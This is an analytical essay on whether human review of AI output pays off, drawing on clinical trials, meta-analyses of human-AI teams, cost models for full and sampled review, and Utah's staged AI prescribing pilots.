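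Even so, clinicians often felt less burdened. Scores for task load and work exhaustion fell in one pilot. In a survey from another, 72% thought the tool could reduce their mental load, while 41% thought it could reduce the time they spent on messages. The 35 studies of AI-drafted replies in Guo and colleagues' later review also showed inconsistent time savings, though clinicians commonly felt less burdened. The relief may be real, since editing can be less tiring than writing from scratch, but it makes people's own estimates of time saved poor evidence.

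Low use of the drafts doesn't fully explain why they didn't save time. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* reports that clinicians in a hospital outside the English-speaking world started from the draft for 58% of messages. They wrote faster when they kept a substantial part of the draft, but they also spent longer reading before acting, so their total time was similar. The clinicians chose which drafts to use, so they may have written faster partly because those messages were easier.

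*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial from late 2023 in which doctors spent a median of 519 seconds per case with GPT-4 and 565 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), an AI assistant made simulated consultations 10.7% longer but also made the doctors more accurate, so the extra time may have been well spent.

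Timings alone do not show how carefully people checked the output. Suppose a memo takes an hour to write without AI. With a model's draft, the writer spends five minutes reading, 15 editing and 40 checking eight claims, at the five minutes per claim that Fan and colleagues' annotators took. This saves no time, but a writer who skips the checking appears to save 40 minutes. A workplace that reports large time savings may therefore have achieved them by checking less.

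### Can a person make the result worse?

In Goh and colleagues' trial, 50 doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Doctors with GPT-4 scored barely higher than those with only their usual references, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it (95% confidence interval 2 to 30).

That gap may overstate the model's advantage. The researchers refined the model's prompt over several rounds, while the doctors wrote their own prompts. The scoring gave points for listing possible diagnoses, evidence for and against each, and next steps, and none for blanks. This favors a model that fills in every box over a doctor who has an hour for six cases and may leave some empty. The model also received cases already written up, so it did not have to examine a patient or decide which facts mattered.

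Still, the trial is one of many in which people with AI did worse than AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments, mostly on non-generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did the same for experiments on generative AI. Both used Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two groups' average scores in standard deviations.

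| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Effect sizes | 370 | 1,955 |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

On average, AI helped people, but the two together did worse than the better of the two alone. In a made-up example, a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a person working alone would answer 750 correctly. The person reviews the model's answers, corrects 30 of the 100 errors, and changes 50 correct answers to wrong ones. That leaves 880 correct answers, which is more than the person would get alone but fewer than the model would.

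Whether human review is worth its cost depends on whether the person or the model is better at the task. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the 2024 analysis found that combinations of people and AI gained 0.46 when the people were stronger and lost 0.54 when the AI was stronger. The reason may be that people who know more than the model can tell when to overrule it. The paper also describes an experiment in which recruiters with a high-quality AI evaluated CVs less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

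Results varied greatly between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular task. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes in the 2026 analysis included a comparison with AI alone. Comparison with the better of the person or the model alone is also a demanding test, because an organization has to choose between them before it knows which will do better. And average scores barely reflect rare, severe mistakes, which are often the reason for having a reviewer.

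Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. People also gained more from AI when it explained its answers, although some experiments have found that explanations make people more likely to accept wrong answers. Both findings about explanations could be true if the AI is right often enough that trusting it more improves results on average. Vaccaro and colleagues' findings are correlations, so other differences between the experiments could explain them.

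Later trials are more favourable to people working with AI, but published studies test models that are well behind the latest ones. A study by Cusacovich and colleagues, published in September 2026, used GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, all with difficult conditions. The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and the right one was among them in 62.3% of consultations without AI and 74.6% with it. The doctors without AI had no reference material either, so any form of help might have produced part of the gain. One author works for Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

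Cusacovich and colleagues also recorded the assistant's suggestions when the doctors could not see them. When the assistant was wrong, doctors who saw its suggestion put the same wrong diagnosis first in 55.8% of cases, and doctors who did not see it did so in 38.8%. The difference could be due to chance. If these figures are typical, reviewers would make many of the errors they accept from AI even without seeing its output, and warnings against trusting AI too much would not prevent those errors.

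### Reviewing some of the output

An organization can review a portion of the drafts, choosing those where an error would do the most harm, those most likely to contain an error, or a random sample.

The cost model implies that the decision to review should depend on risk. If 1% of outputs contain an error, reviewers catch 40% of those errors and each review costs $10, then review is worth its cost only when an error would do more than $2,500 of harm. A clinic could therefore check every message about drug doses and send appointment reminders without review. Similarly, Anthropic's usage policy requires a person to review an insurance refusal but not a full approval. However, someone has to judge the risk in advance, and a message that seems routine may be important, as when a patient asks to move an appointment and mentions chest pain in the last line.

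Reviewing only the uncertain drafts can cost far less, if the software can identify them. Suppose it flags 150 of the 1,000 drafts, and these contain six of the ten errors. Errors are four times as common in the flagged drafts as in the full set, so assume the reviewer's catch rate recovers to 50%.

| Drafts reviewed | Number | Errors removed | Cost per error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 4 | $2,500 |
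| Flagged as uncertain | 150 | 3 | $500 |
| Random 10% sample | 100 | 0.4 | $2,500 |

A reviewer who checks only the 150 flagged drafts out of 1,000 removes three-quarters as many errors as one who checks them all, in 15% of the time. The reviewer could also use the saved time to check more carefully, spending about 13 minutes on each flagged draft instead of two. But the four errors in unflagged drafts all reach the finished work, and they will be the ones the model made with confidence. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, most of the remaining mistakes were likewise in sentences that no person saw.

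Reviewing a random sample of outputs removes few errors, so its main value is to show whether the error rate has changed. If the rate rose from 1% to 5% after a model update, a reviewer who catches 40% of errors would have an 87% chance of finding at least one in a sample of 100. The reviewer would still underestimate the new rate, on average finding errors in only 2% of outputs.

Checking a small sample leaves much uncertainty about the error rate. In the 2026 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, AI agents searched for the papers, screened them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each of three stages. Even if a check of 30 papers found no errors, the true error rate could be almost 10%. The researchers describe their review as a sanity check and recommend larger independent audits.

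### Utah's acne-prescribing pilot

In October 2026, Nolla Health announced a pilot in Utah that reduces human review in stages. Its AI issues first prescriptions for acne to adults without an office visit. For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve every prescription before it goes out. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. In the third stage, physicians review only a sample.

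Accounts differ on how humans review prescriptions in Utah's AI prescribing pilot. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which draws on the company's blog post, describes two physicians independently approving each prescription in the first stage, reviews at least weekly in the second, and a 10% sample each month in the third. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes one physician approving each prescription, then daily reviews, then a weekly sample.

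The pilot combines all three kinds of partial review. It limits the risk by covering only topical treatments and excluding severe acne, and the AI can choose only from preapproved options, so it can't invent a drug. In the last stage, physicians still review the sample and every case that involves an escalation or a side effect. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars the company, Nolla, from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm caused by the AI's output.

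According to ABC News, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written state approval to reach the next stage. The agreement target is not very demanding, since Nolla says clinicians already agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in earlier cases. Agreement can also be misleading if physicians see the recommendation first, because they may accept a choice they would not have made themselves. Asking them to choose a treatment before seeing the AI's recommendation would be a stronger test.

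The number of patients also limits what the early stages can reveal. If the AI made a serious error in 1% of cases, there would be a 37% chance of seeing none in the first 100 patients, but less than a 1% chance of seeing none in 500. If the error rate were 0.1%, there would be a 61% chance of seeing none even in 500. Staged review is therefore likely to find common failures but can easily miss rare ones. Missing rare failures may be acceptable for acne creams, but much less so for drugs that can kill.

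People can disagree strongly about which tasks are low-risk. In an earlier Utah pilot, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. Physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then about 10% at random, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a summary by the law firm Dinsmore. In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) argued that renewals are not a low-risk administrative task, because a patient's condition may have changed, a blood test may be overdue or a new drug may interact with the old one.

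About three months after launch, Utah's Doctronic pilot was still in its first stage, in which a practitioner authorized every request. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page on the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reports that the office had heard of no serious safety incidents. Where the AI and clinicians disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

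### The case for reviewing everything

Full review can make sense even when it catches very little, because a few errors may account for most of the harm. Suppose 99 errors in 100 cost $100 each and the other costs $1 million. The average cost is about $10,100, well above the $2,500 at which review pays in the earlier example. But someone who looked at a few dozen errors would probably conclude that they were trivial. The benefit also depends on the reviewer catching the expensive error. In Biro and colleagues' experiment, only five of 20 doctors noticed a child's diabetic emergency, though even a one-in-four chance of preventing a $1 million loss is worth $250,000 on average.

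Review before use also matters most when nobody can undo the mistake. A physician who learns a week later that an acne cream was the wrong one can change it, but a lawyer can't take back a brief already filed, and a patient may already have taken the wrong dose. In such cases, checking a sample of the output afterwards is no substitute for reviewing it before use.

Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, expect that automating routine cases would leave clinicians with only the hardest ones, and that clinicians would become complacent and lose their skills. This is an opinion rather than a measurement. It is a better argument for having clinicians do some cases from scratch than for having them approve hundreds of drafts that are nearly always right, because approving drafts gives them little practice in diagnosis.

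Full review that catches few errors can also do harm, because other people may rely on it. A pharmacist who knows that a doctor approved a prescription may look at it less carefully. If the doctor spent only five seconds on it, the patient may be less safe than if the pharmacist had known that nobody had checked the prescription.

Full review is easier to justify when a system is new, because nobody yet knows its error rate or the reviewers' catch rate, and the cost model needs both. Recording what reviewers change gives only the product of the two rates. Four corrections in 1,000 drafts could mean that reviewers caught four of five errors or four of 40. To tell these cases apart, an organization can plant known errors in some of the drafts, count how many the reviewers find, and remove the rest before anyone uses the work.
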